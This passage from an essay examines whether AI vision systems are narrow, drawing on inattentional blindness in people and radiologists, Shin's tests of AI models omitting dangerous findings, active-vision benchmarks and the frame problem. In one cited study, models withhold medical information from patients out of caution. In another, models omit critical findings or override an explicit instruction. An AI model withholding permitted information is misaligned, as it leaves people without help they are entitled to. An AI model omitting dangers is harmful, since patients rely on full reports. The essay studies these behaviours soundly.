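The inner layers of a nodule detector might therefore respond differently to a broken rib and a healthy one. An engineer could test this by freezing those layers and training a small classifier on their output, using scans with labelled fractures. This might fail because training can also teach a network to ignore things. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that had become insensitive to nearly all the features people use to recognise an object. But if the classifier worked, it would refute the strong version of the claim, in which a broken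 rib leaves no trace anywhere in the calculations. The original product still couldn't report the fracture.

### Finding anomalies without a list

Some systems are designed to find things that nobody has listed. An anomaly detector learns what is normal and flags whatever departs from it. *Towards Open World Detection* (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025) describes a simple version from 1997 for fixed cameras. For each pixel, the program keeps a running average of brightness or colour and a measure of how much it usually varies. It treats a pixel as part of something new when its value falls well outside the usual range. The program would flag a person, a fox or a fallen branch in an empty car park without needing a label for any of them.

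Designers still have to decide what counts as normal and how large a difference is worth flagging. The 1997 method had trouble with changing backgrounds. A later one let each pixel have several normal values so that it could handle waving trees and moving water.

Chest scans would make that choice difficult. Incidental findings were so common among the veterans in Boston that a program flagging every departure from a textbook chest would flag almost everyone. It might well mark a broken rib, but it could also mark old scars and harmless cysts, and a radiologist would have to work out which mattered. Still, anomaly detectors are an exception to the claim, because they are told only what to ignore and can flag things their makers never thought of.

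### Replacing the list with any phrase

Open-vocabulary systems avoid a fixed list in another way, by letting users describe in words anything they want the system to look for. The best-known example is CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length.

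OpenAI trained the two networks together on images paired with text, 32,768 pairs at a time. As the textbook chapter in *Generative Models* (2026) explains, the training procedure compares every image in a batch with every text. It then adjusts the weights so that true pairs become more similar and all the other combinations less similar. The measure of similarity, which *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) gives in full, is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

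similarity = (image vector · text vector) ÷ (length of image vector × length of text vector)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For example, if an image has the vector (3, 4) and the phrase "a photo of a dog" has the vector (4, 3), the numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. If "a photo of a teapot" had the vector (4, −3), the numerator would be 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity would be zero. Real vectors have many more entries, but the calculation is the same.

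To classify an image, a user writes one phrase for each possible answer, and CLIP calculates how similar the image is to each phrase. The user can add an answer without retraining CLIP. For example, someone looking for broken ribs can type "a photo of a broken rib", although CLIP may do badly if it has learned little about such images. This flexibility is a serious objection to the claim in its original form, because the makers of CLIP did not decide in advance what it could look for.

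But the usual way of choosing an answer again limits the model to a closed list. CLIP multiplies the similarities by a scaling factor and converts the results to probabilities with softmax. Say the factor is 100 and the list has two phrases, whose similarities to an image are 0.20 and 0.15. The scores are 20 and 15, so the first phrase gets a probability of 99.3%, even if neither phrase describes the image. The user can change the list at any time, but it is still closed for any one image. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that such models remain vulnerable to things outside the list, despite training on huge amounts of internet data.

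A user can avoid the forced choice by dropping softmax and accepting a phrase only if its similarity passes a threshold. The next question is how often these models recognise unusual things when someone supplies the right phrase.

### A test with 560 unusual concepts

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tried to answer this with a benchmark called OODConceptBench. It has 560 short phrases in seven categories, including fictional things, culturally specific things, fine differences in texture, unusual viewpoints, and images in which written words conflict with what is visible. The researchers collected pictures from web searches and image generators, then removed those that a CLIP model scored as too similar to common categories or to a set of rarer ones. This left 30,752 images. A harder subset contains the 14,285 that the same CLIP model scored as least similar to their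 own phrases.

Each model had its own threshold because similarity scores differ in scale between models. The researchers took 2,000 ordinary images of digits, pets and other familiar things, and found each image's highest similarity to any of the benchmark's phrases. They set the threshold so that only about 5% of these images scored above it. A model counted as recognising a benchmark image if the image's similarity to the correct phrase was above that model's threshold.

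| | Full set | Harder subset |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 37 models | 79.8% | 59.6% |
| Worst of 37 models | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Average of models from 2021 | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| Average of models from 2024 | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| Average of models from 2025 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

No model reached 80% on the full set or 60% on the harder subset, and the model that scored highest on both is from 2023. On the harder subset, the models recognised an average of 68.9% of the fictional things but only 24.6% of the images that depended on fine detail or texture. A user can enter any phrase, but a model won't necessarily recognise what the phrase describes.

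The exact percentages deserve some caution. Luo and colleagues checked the pictures for technical faults but relied on automatic filters to remove irrelevant search results. A picture that doesn't show what its phrase describes would tend to have a low similarity to that phrase, so it could end up in the harder subset. Some apparent failures may therefore come from wrong labels. The benchmark also has no human scores for comparison, and a different threshold would change the results.

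A further experiment suggests that the models extract some useful information from these pictures despite their low scores. The researchers froze CLIP's image network and trained a simple classifier to separate benchmark images from ordinary ones. With one labelled example of each, the classifier was right 62.7% of the time on the full set, where guessing would give 50%. With 30 of each, it was right 88.7% of the time. Separating unusual images from ordinary ones is much easier than naming what they show, but the result supports the point that a network's inner features can contain more information than its usual answers include.

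All 37 models match images to text, and none is a leading conversational model such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Conversational models can answer in their own words, so they don't need a user to supply the right phrase. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Recognition with Large Language Model* (2023) describes an early step in this direction, a system that uses a language model to name objects without a list. In one widely used photo collection, annotators had to label every computer monitor "tv" because their list had no closer match. The system could give more fitting names than the official labels. OODConceptBench cannot show how well such systems would do on its images.

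### Which systems the claim fits

The broken rib helps test how far the claim extends, because each kind of system would need something different to report it.

| Kind of system | What it can report | What it would need to report a broken rib |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set detector | Findings on a fixed list | A new output and scans with labelled fractures |
| Open-set system | Listed findings or "unknown" | The ability to pick out the rib and reject it as unfamiliar, which still wouldn't name it |
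| Anomaly detector | Departures from what it learned as normal | A fracture that stands out from normal variation, and a person to interpret it |
| Image-text matching model | Phrases that a user supplies | A user who thinks of entering "broken rib", and a good enough match |
| Conversational vision-language model | Anything it can describe in words | The ability to recognise the fracture, and a reason to mention it |

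The nodule detector can report only the findings its makers chose, and in that sense the claim is true. This limit comes from its design, so neither sharper perception nor a higher score on its own task would remove it. But a network can respond to things its makers did not have in mind, as the pneumonia network did, so the claim is false if it is about what the network responds to.

An image-text matching model lets the user, rather than the maker, choose what to look for. That weakens the argument considerably, because the same model can search for a nodule and then for a fracture. It still can't report a fracture that nobody asked about. A conversational model could, though it may not if the user asks a narrow question.

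## How people and AI models miss what they are not looking for

The argument assumes that a person would notice a broken rib that a machine leaves out of its report. Psychologists have been testing how well people notice the unexpected since the 1970s, and a 2026 study ran a similar test on AI models.

### The gorilla among the basketball players

*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) describes the best-known of these experiments, in which 192 people watched a 75-second video of two teams, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs. Each viewer counted one team's passes, and half the viewers had the harder job of counting bounced and aerial passes separately. After about 45 seconds, either a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit took five seconds to walk through the game.

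The experimenters then asked a series of questions, starting with whether the viewer had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen. Overall, 46% of the viewers missed the event. Only one person who didn't mention it at the first question mentioned it at a later one. Some of the videos were composites with semi-transparent players, which made the event harder to notice, but a third of those who watched ordinary footage missed it too. In an extra test, the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and half of the 12 viewers still missed it.

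Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on another task. People in earlier umbrella experiments always noticed the woman when they had nothing to count, which shows that the task matters.

Whether people noticed the gorilla also depended on which team they followed. The gorilla was black, and 58% of people following the black team noticed it, compared with 27% of those following the white team. The umbrella woman wore pale colours that matched neither team, and people noticed her about equally often whichever team they followed. An attentional set is what a task prepares an observer to notice, and here it seems to have included colour. Simons and Chabris could not tell whether looking for black shirts made the gorilla easier to notice or ignoring black shirts made it harder.

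Knowing about the gorilla doesn't stop people from missing other things. In *But did you see the gorilla*, Simons describes a 2010 sequel in which viewers expected a gorilla and watched for it so closely that they overlooked other unexpected events.

### Gorillas and second tumours in medical scans

Even radiologists, who look for abnormalities for a living, can miss what they are not looking for. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest CT scans for lung nodules, and pasted a picture of a gorilla into the last set. The gorilla was about 48 times the size of the nodules, according to McDonough (2024) in *The Limits of Computer Vision, and of Our Own*, but 20 of the 24 radiologists (83%) missed it. Eye-tracking showed that radiologists could look straight at it without noticing. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) reports that none of the participants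 without medical training noticed it.

Some of the five radiology experiments covered by *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) used things that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass, which may seem a fairer test than a gorilla in the lung. According to the review, inattentional blindness doesn't explain every missed finding. For example, radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality after finding another one, an effect called satisfaction of search.

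*Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) describes a 48-year-old woman with a cancerous lump in her right breast. A later CT scan showed a mass in her left breast, which was also cancerous. When doctors re-examined her mammogram, they found a sign of the second tumour that they had overlooked.

Radiologists who find one abnormality sometimes miss another. These errors account for up to a third of misreadings in some areas of radiology, according to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021). The paper reviews three explanations, each with some evidence. Radiologists may stop searching too soon after the first find, they may start looking for things that resemble it, or it may use up attention and memory needed for the rest of the search.

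Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, found good evidence that people stop searching too soon. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and asked people to find them all. Some scenes contained a face that was easy to spot, some a hard one, and some both. Sixty people with no medical training found the hard face 58.3% of the time when it was alone, but only 48.1% when the scene also contained an easy one. Among eighteen radiologists, the rate fell from 68.5% to 50.0%, although that group was smaller than the researchers wanted.

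When the untrained group missed the hard face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only one, but 12.8 seconds if they had already found an easy one. People who gave up sooner after finding the first face also tended to show a larger effect. Unlike the people watching basketball, the searchers knew there might be something else to find. People can therefore miss things they have been told to look for, much as the detector in the living room missed an elephant that was on its list.

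### What AI models leave out of a narrow report

Shin (2026) found in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* that a narrow request can have a similar effect on AI models. Shin paired each of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with each of eight dangerous findings, such as a collapsed lung with air building up under pressure, to create 64 written radiology scenarios. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic received each scenario with three instructions: report all clinically significant findings (open), give a detailed work-up of the nodule (focused), and report only the nodule and mention nothing else (exclusive).

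The study measures what it calls the inattentional gap:

gap for one scenario = R(open) − R(task)

R is 1 if the model mentions the dangerous finding and 0 if it doesn't. The calculation includes only scenarios in which the model mentioned the finding when asked openly, because in the others it might have been unable to recognise the finding. For example, suppose a model mentions the finding in 50 scenarios when asked openly, but in only 10 of those 50 when asked about the nodule. The gap is 1 for 40 of the scenarios and 0 for the other 10, so the average gap is 0.8.

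| Share of scenarios in which the model reported the danger | Open request | Focused request | Exclusive request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

Shin used two AI models to judge the answers, but they read only the first 1,500 characters of each, so they could have missed a warning near the end of a long answer. In a repeat of the focused test three weeks later, the judges read the full answers and found that the two OpenAI models had reported the danger about 20% of the time. The original figures for these models may have been too low, but the gap is still large. In the same repeat, GPT-4o completed the nodule work-up in 88% of scenarios but left out the danger in 80%, so it would have scored well if tested only on nodules.

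The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, where the models had to report on the vehicle ahead. With a focused request, they mentioned a second hazard, such as a child entering the road, between 58% and 97% of the time. Shin thinks the effect was weaker because the driving hazards stood out more. People also miss hazards like these. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which people looked at photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive. One in ten didn't report a child running towards the road.

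Some models seem more likely to report the danger when their answers are longer. When Shin added one question about the nodule to a request for a report, answers averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the danger. With three questions, the average was 1,046 characters, and Haiku reported the danger 88% of the time. The OpenAI models still left it out, so extra length alone was not enough for them.

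### Counting ribs

Shin also ran a test closer to the gorilla experiment, using 12 chest-related images. Shin made four versions of each image by pasting either a yellow star or a faint disc on the left or the right, for a total of 48 test pictures. The models had to count the pairs of ribs or, in a separate run, describe everything they saw, including anything unexpected or artificial.

While counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, Haiku mentioned it in 50% of the pictures, and Sonnet in 54%. When asked to describe everything, the four models mentioned it between 79% and 96% of the time. In 21 of 22 usable pictures, GPT-4o mentioned the star when asked for a full description but not while counting ribs. Some of these mentions may have been guesses, because GPT-4o also claimed to see an artificial object in 36% of the images without one.

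Sonnet's miss rate was 46%, the same as for the people watching basketball, but that is a coincidence, because a larger star or a fainter gorilla would have changed the numbers. Shin later found that two of the images were duplicates, one was an anatomical drawing and one was a photograph of old X-ray equipment. Leaving these out didn't change the direction of the results.

A pasted star is also a poor substitute for disease. In Shin's pilot test with real X-rays, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open-ended question but did not mention it when asked to count ribs. The AI judges disagreed about findings like this too often for Shin to give reliable figures.

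### More capable models and a second reader

Three more capable models took a smaller test with 24 of the radiology scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the danger 83% to 96% of the time when the request was focused or exclusive. In one answer it mentioned "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". Shin then told it that any mention of other findings would count as a failure, and it still reported the danger in 96% of scenarios.

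GPT-5, which works through a problem before answering, never reported the danger with either narrow request. But many of its answers were empty because it had used up its output limit on reasoning, which left only nine usable comparisons for the focused request and 21 for the exclusive one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the danger at most 9% of the time. Greater capability evidently doesn't guarantee a fuller report. Shin suspects that companies train their models to balance following instructions and reporting dangers differently, but outsiders can't check this without details of the training.

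Having a second model check the reports worked well. GPT-4o mini wrote a focused report on each of the 24 scenarios and never mentioned the danger. When Sonnet was given the original description and the report and asked to point out any critical finding the report had omitted, it caught all 24. Sonnet had earlier left out about half of the dangers when asked for a nodule work-up, so the different question probably mattered more than the different model.

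A second reader that always raised an alarm would also have caught every omission, so Shin tested Sonnet on 24 similar scenarios with no hidden danger. It raised a false alert in three, or 12%, but didn't invent an emergency in any. One alert was a disagreement with the advice about the nodule, and the other two were about missing statements. These results are promising, but in the scenarios with a hidden danger, the description stated it in words, and a second reader of real scans would first have to recognise it in the image.

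These results come from one researcher's work with small sets of artificial cases. Shin spot-checked the AI judges' decisions, but no panel of radiologists reviewed the answers. Haiku was both a judge and a test subject, although removing its votes on its own answers changed the results little. The companies have released newer models since June 2026, so the percentages may be out of date.

### The objection that the models merely obeyed

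A model told to report only the nodule has arguably made no mistake when it does so. Shin replies that instructions also cause inattentional blindness in people, who missed the gorilla because they had been told to count passes. Shin also cites a case in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning when asked whether a patient had melanoma. On this view, a prompt determines a model's attentional set much as an instruction determines a person's.

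The reply is weakest for the exclusive request. Simons and Chabris asked participants repeatedly about the gorilla, and people still said they hadn't noticed one. A model told to mention nothing else may notice something and not report it, so the zeros in the last column of the table mostly measure obedience. The focused request is a better comparison because it left the models free to add a warning.

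The test would have matched the gorilla experiment more closely if Shin had let the model finish counting ribs and then asked whether it had noticed anything else. Instead, Shin made the open request in a separate run. Even a follow-up question would be easier for the model than for the people watching basketball, because the model would still have the image and they had only their memories.

Doing only what was asked may explain why a finding was left out, but it does not make the omission acceptable. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists are generally expected to report clinically significant findings beyond the one they were looking for. How much they should report is debated, because many of these findings turn out to be harmless and cause needless worry and treatment. That concern hardly applies to a collapsed lung, and a radiologist who described only the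 nodule could not use the wording of the request as an excuse.

### Failing to detect and failing to report

An observer can fail to report something because they never detected it or because they detected it and left it out. The people who missed the gorilla were not withholding it, since they answered direct questions about it. An earlier experiment that Simons and Chabris describe also makes it unlikely that they saw the gorilla and immediately forgot it. When the video stopped with the umbrella woman halfway across the screen, only 7% of viewers reported her.

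People may take in something about an object they say they didn't notice. In an experiment from *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, some people said they had noticed nothing and then had to say whether an extra line was red or blue. As a group they did better than chance, but their sensitivity was low (0.38, where 0 means guessing). They may have processed the line without being aware of it, or some of them may have noticed it faintly and been reluctant to say so.

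Radiologists, too, often miss things they have looked at. In one study of chest X-rays that Adamo and colleagues review, readers' eyes had landed on about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. They either didn't look long enough to recognise the abnormality, or looked long enough but decided it was nothing.

The models in Shin's written scenarios are better described as failing to report the danger than as failing to notice it, because the text stated the danger and the models named it almost every time they were asked for all findings. Models also withheld information in *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), where they shared more with a doctor than with a patient who had the same problem. One gave a doctor a schedule for gradually coming off a sedative but withheld it from a patient. The likely cause there is caution about safety rather than a narrow task, but the omission doesn't show in either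 case that the model lacked the information.

The star is harder to classify, because a model's answer to an open request doesn't reveal what happened inside it while it was counting ribs. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) developed a way to study such processing by translating a model's internal state into a ranking of words. A high rank for "bicycle" suggests that the state contains information about a bicycle. In the models they studied, a vision network processes the image before the model combines it with the user's question, so the question can't affect that first stage.

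The question did affect later layers. Huang and Wang gave a model called Qwen3-VL-8B 100 photographs and asked three questions about each, every one referring to a different object without naming it. In the later layers, the name of the object being asked about became much more likely to rank above the names of the other two. In a separate example, the picture showed a cup and a book. The model answered "cup" both when asked about the cup directly and when told to ignore the book and name the other object, but "book" ranked much lower internally when the model was told to ignore it.

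That example suggests that an instruction can change a model's answer and also weaken the information about an object in the model's later layers. A model that leaves out the star while counting ribs may therefore not have fully recognised it. But this is only one picture, and the ranking of a word is an indirect measure.

### What this means for general intelligence

People are the standard example of general intelligence, but focusing on a task can make them miss a gorilla, as 20 of the 24 radiologists did. Such a lapse therefore doesn't rule out general intelligence, which weakens the argument that narrow attention is evidence against it.

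A defender of the argument can reply that human lapses are partial and temporary. More than half of the people counting passes noticed the gorilla or the umbrella woman, and the reports on the Boston veterans' scans included many incidental findings. This reply is fair, but it changes the argument against general intelligence, which now has to show that a system can't get beyond its task. Narrow attention alone doesn't show that.

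Radiologists can find problems they weren't asked about partly because of their training. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that they rarely make incidental findings by chance. They know what to look for, and some use search routines designed to find problems other than the main one. In effect, training adds to the things they look for, but the gorilla was not among them.

AI models vary widely in how far they go beyond a request. Opus 4.8 reported the danger in nearly every scenario despite an explicit order not to, while GPT-5 left it out even when the request didn't forbid mentioning other findings. But Opus still wrote about the nodule as asked, whereas a person counting passes can stop and watch the gorilla. Shin's tests don't show whether any model would drop its task because of something faint in an image, or look again to find out what it was.

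The nodule detector is limited in a more basic way. Someone who missed the gorilla can watch the video again without counting, and GPT-4o names the collapsed lung when a user asks for all findings, but no request will get the detector to report a broken rib. That is a good reason to call it narrow, whether or not people miss things too.

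## Choosing where to look and deciding what matters

A radiologist unsure about a spot on a scan can scroll through neighbouring slices to find out whether it is a nodule or a blood vessel. The nodule detector cannot do this, which suggests a stronger version of the argument's second claim, that recognition systems see sharply enough but cannot direct their own attention.

Directing attention involves choosing where to look to complete a task. Researchers can measure this ability, and AI models are getting better at it. Directing attention also involves deciding what is worth looking at when there is no task, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine could do that.

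### Why one view can be too few

The Russian psychologist Alfred Yarbus recorded people's eye movements as they looked at a painting, and found that their eyes took different paths depending on what he asked them about it. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that where people look depends on the task as well as the picture. It also describes how Ruzena Bajcsy and other computer scientists took up the idea in the 1980s. Some visual problems that have no definite answer for a passive observer have one for an observer who can control the camera.

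Distance is a simple example. The size of an object's image in a camera is

image size = focal length × object size ÷ distance

A ball 10 centimetres across at a distance of one metre therefore makes an image of the same size as a ball one metre across at ten metres. A sharper camera would not help to tell which is nearer. But if the camera moves sideways, each image shifts:

image shift = focal length × camera movement ÷ distance

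If a camera with a focal length of 50 millimetres moves 10 centimetres, the image of the near ball shifts by 5 millimetres and that of the far ball by 0.5. An observer who knows how far the camera moved can work out both distances, as long as the balls stayed still.

In 1991, Dana Ballard, another computer scientist, added that being able to move its gaze saves an observer computation, because it can limit detailed calculations to where it is looking instead of doing them across the whole scene.

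Observation can be active even when the camera doesn't move. A person studying a photograph, for example, uses what they have found so far to choose which parts to look at again. Current vision-language models usually convert a picture into a fixed sequence of numbers before they start to reason. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could still shift its attention among those numbers as it reasons, so one can't tell from its design whether it observes actively. They therefore tested how models behave.

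### People and models on ActiveVision

Their benchmark, ActiveVision, appeared in July 2026 and has 17 tasks with five pictures each, or 85 items. Some tasks involve counting scattered things, others following a path such as a tangled rope, and others comparing a shape with candidates elsewhere in the picture. A program draws random shapes and paths, and an image generator turns the drawing into something like a photograph. Random shapes are hard to put into words, so a model can't describe the picture once and then work from its description.

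| | Percentage correct |
|---|---|
| Three people, average | 96.1 |
| GPT-5.5, the best model without tools | 10.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 without tools | 3.5 |
| Coding agent using Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.7 |
| Coding agent using GPT-5.5 | 37.6 |
| Coding agent using Claude Fable 5 | 50.6 |

People took about 34 seconds per item. GPT-5.5 got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. When it answered without reasoning first, it got two items right, the same number as when it was given the questions without the pictures. With its longest reasoning, it got nine right, at nearly a hundred times the cost.

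Zhang and colleagues found regular patterns in the errors. Models undercounted, and they missed a larger share in crowded pictures. When following a path, they usually went wrong within the first two steps. When comparing shapes, they tended to report no differences.

The coding agents could write and run their own image-processing programs. This helped most with comparisons, because a program can cut out a shape and measure it. Following paths remained difficult. The three agents solved one, three and ten of the 25 path items. Across the whole benchmark, they averaged 12 to 15 minutes per item.

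With only five pictures per task, the score for any one task is uncertain. Only exact answers counted, so a model that found nine regions out of ten got no credit. But people scored nearly perfectly under the same rule, so the image generator probably hadn't spoiled many of the pictures.

### Counting the gaps in a net

In one task, the observer has to count the enclosed areas in a network of lines. One picture showed beads joined by strands, lying on cobblestones. A person can go from gap to gap and count. The agent using GPT-5.5 used a formula that goes back to the mathematician Leonhard Euler:

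enclosed areas = strands − beads + 1

The formula works for any connected net whose strands don't cross. Such a net can be built from a single bead by adding one strand at a time. Each new strand either adds a bead or joins two beads already in the net, and only the second kind closes off an area. Every bead after the first accounts for one strand, so the number of areas equals the number of remaining strands.

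The net had 68 beads and 77 strands, so the right answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. The agent used a program to pick out the beads and strands by colour, but the texture of the stones caused errors. The program found only 56 beads and 67 strands, so the agent answered 67 − 56 + 1 = 12. The method and arithmetic were correct, but the agent did not notice that its program had missed part of the net.

A similar failure occurred with a picture of a hedge maze, when an agent's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor and marked a route through it. The agent then reported that the route never crossed a hedge, though Zhang and colleagues note that a glance at the marked picture would have shown that it did. Code can do much of the looking, but someone still has to look at the result to check it.

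### How newer models look

These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest later comparison and covers Astra and five other models on 55 benchmarks, though not ActiveVision. Astra scored 96.0 on reasoning about flat layouts, where people score 95.8, and 82.7 on counting, where people score 94.0. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw a floor plan of an apartment from about 20 photographs, and Gemini 4 Carbon matches the human score. ActiveVision results from mid-2026 are therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do now, although none of these tests directly replaces ActiveVision.

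AI models are still weak at interpreting real photographs. *MarrBench* (2026) tested ten models on classic vision tasks, such as outlining every gland in a tissue sample. The top model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 73.8 on computer-generated images and 40.8 on real ones.

Models can now zoom in, crop and measure, but more looking doesn't always help. In one task from Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models had to determine the height of a faint protein spot in a laboratory image. Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly in six turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns, viewed 20 images and got it wrong, apparently because it measured the printed label instead of the spot. The best model on the full benchmark, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 64% of the questions correctly on all three attempts.

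*MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice of where to look more directly. A grey screen hid a picture of a handwritten digit, which the model had to explore through a movable window. The picture was 224 pixels wide and the window 64, and each move shifted the window by 32 pixels. The window could take six positions across and six down, so the model had 36 steps.

The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, recognised 98% of the digits when it was shown the whole image and 75% when it viewed the image through the window. GPT-5.6 Sol answered after fewer than six steps on average and got 37% right, so it probably stopped too early. Claude 5 Sonnet took about 16 steps but got only 23% right.

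Some models had looked in enough places but couldn't combine what they had found. In one version of the test, Gemini 3.6 Flash had to rely on its own written notes about earlier glimpses and got 47% right. It got 89% when Toh and colleagues pasted the same glimpses into one picture. In *3DHarnessBench* (2026), where models reconstruct objects as computer code, Gemini 3.1 Pro was instead held back mainly by the views it chose, because it inspected the object less than other models did and stopped early.

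The best AI systems routinely direct their attention to a given task, but they are less reliable than people at tasks that require careful tracing or counting.

### Dennett's robots and the frame problem

In all these tests, someone told the model what to find out. But a person who comes home and smells gas doesn't need to be told that the smell matters more than the colour of the curtains. It is hard to explain how anyone picks out what matters, and philosophers call this the frame problem.

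In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Dennett introduces the problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon too, but hadn't worked out that the bomb would come along.

The designers then build R1D1, which works out the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Their third robot, R2D1, can label each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant implications to ignore, until its bomb explodes too.

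The name "frame problem" originally referred to a narrower difficulty in programs that planned by logical deduction. These programs needed rules for everything an action leaves unchanged, such as a rule that a blue block stays blue when someone moves it. With 50 kinds of action and 100 properties, a program could need 5,000 rules, most of them stating that a property stays the same. Designers tried to avoid writing these rules by assuming that nothing changes unless the definition of the action mentions it. But that assumption leads back to R1's mistake, because the definition of pulling a wagon doesn't mention that a bomb on the wagon moves too.

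Dennett is interested in the broader problem of how anyone finds the right piece of knowledge in time to use it. More knowledge would not solve this problem. R1D1 might know that the bomb has a 99.7% chance of staying on the wagon, but it would still have to find that fact among others about door hinges and the absence of elephants. Dennett concludes that a robot needs to be one that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", without first examining everything it ignores.

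Some researchers doubt that the problem is so deep. Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) reports Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars's argument that nobody had shown it to be insoluble, since there are better ways to find a fact than checking every fact in turn. The post objects that the list of possible implications is infinite, not just long. That is a serious difficulty for R1D1, which derives implications one by one, but less so for a system that doesn't list them.

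Modern neural networks don't draw up such a list. Training adjusts their weights so that some features of a situation strongly affect the answer and others barely do, so a network needs no separate step to dismiss the colour of the walls. This is close to what Dennett asked for, but the network may have learned to ignore the wrong things. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives an example with people standing around a small aircraft in a hangar. The aircraft's open access panels show that they are crew preparing it. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that they were visitors. Elorian chose which examples to publish, so this one doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

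Hubert Dreyfus, the critic of the first-step fallacy, thought the robots' designers were wrong to treat the world as a collection of neutral facts. A program that stores relevance as another fact needs further facts to determine when that one applies. In Dreyfus's view, people avoid this because their bodies, needs and habits make some things stand out. To someone making a sandwich, the knife stands out and the pattern on the wallpaper doesn't. Dennett granted that Dreyfus had come close to the frame problem without naming it, but considered it "everyone's problem, not just a problem for AI", because people must solve it somehow too.

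### The argument that only living things can judge relevance

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) go further than Dreyfus in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They argue that every organism, even a bacterium, can judge what is relevant to it, and that no machine running an algorithm can fully do so. Their argument has roughly four premises.

1. Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter in the world.
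2. An algorithm works only within a frame of possible inputs, actions and goals that its programmers set up, directly or indirectly.
3. Someone or something must choose the frame first, and using another algorithm to choose it leads to an endless regress.
4. Things matter only to a being with goals of its own, and only living things have such goals, because they must keep rebuilding themselves to stay alive.

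The first premise is plausible, but an observer can respond to something without having it on a list. The pneumonia network responded to metal tokens even though nobody had programmed it to detect them.

That example also casts doubt on the second premise. The network's designers chose its inputs and labels, but those choices did not determine which features of an X-ray it would use. Jaeger and colleagues reply that a frame can be indirect and implicit, as in many modern forms of machine learning. But if the term is that broad, people seem to have a frame too, since evolution gave them particular senses and a particular kind of brain.

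The regress in the third premise is a real danger for a robot like R2D1, which reasons about what to reason about. The regress stops if some of the selection happens without reasoning. A loud bang gets a person's attention without deliberation, and a network's trained weights could select what to process in a similar way.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can't fully capture the judgement of relevance. They also compare this conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that a consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove every truth. Even if their conclusion is right, that wouldn't mean a machine must notice less than a person, because people also miss relevant things.

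### Curiosity, subgoals and having something at stake

The fourth premise is the most important, because it would rule out machines however well they performed. One possible counterexample is curiosity-driven learning, in which a program gets a reward for encountering things it failed to predict. A simple version is

reward = (what happened − what the program predicted)²

Suppose a program presses a button, a door opens, and the program's reward is the square of its prediction error. If 1 stands for an open door and the program had predicted 0, its reward is 1, which leads it to investigate the door without being told to. After some practice it predicts 0.9, so the reward falls to 0.01 and the program does better by trying something else.

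But a screen of random static never becomes predictable, so this program could keep watching it indefinitely. Designers can reduce the problem by rewarding improvements in prediction instead. Jaeger and colleagues discuss a similar theory about the brain, in which attention goes to whatever reduces prediction errors quickly, and object that the theory takes the agent's goals for granted. Their objection applies here too, because things that are easy to learn about may not matter. A curious program chooses what to look at without being given a task, but that is only a small part of judging relevance.

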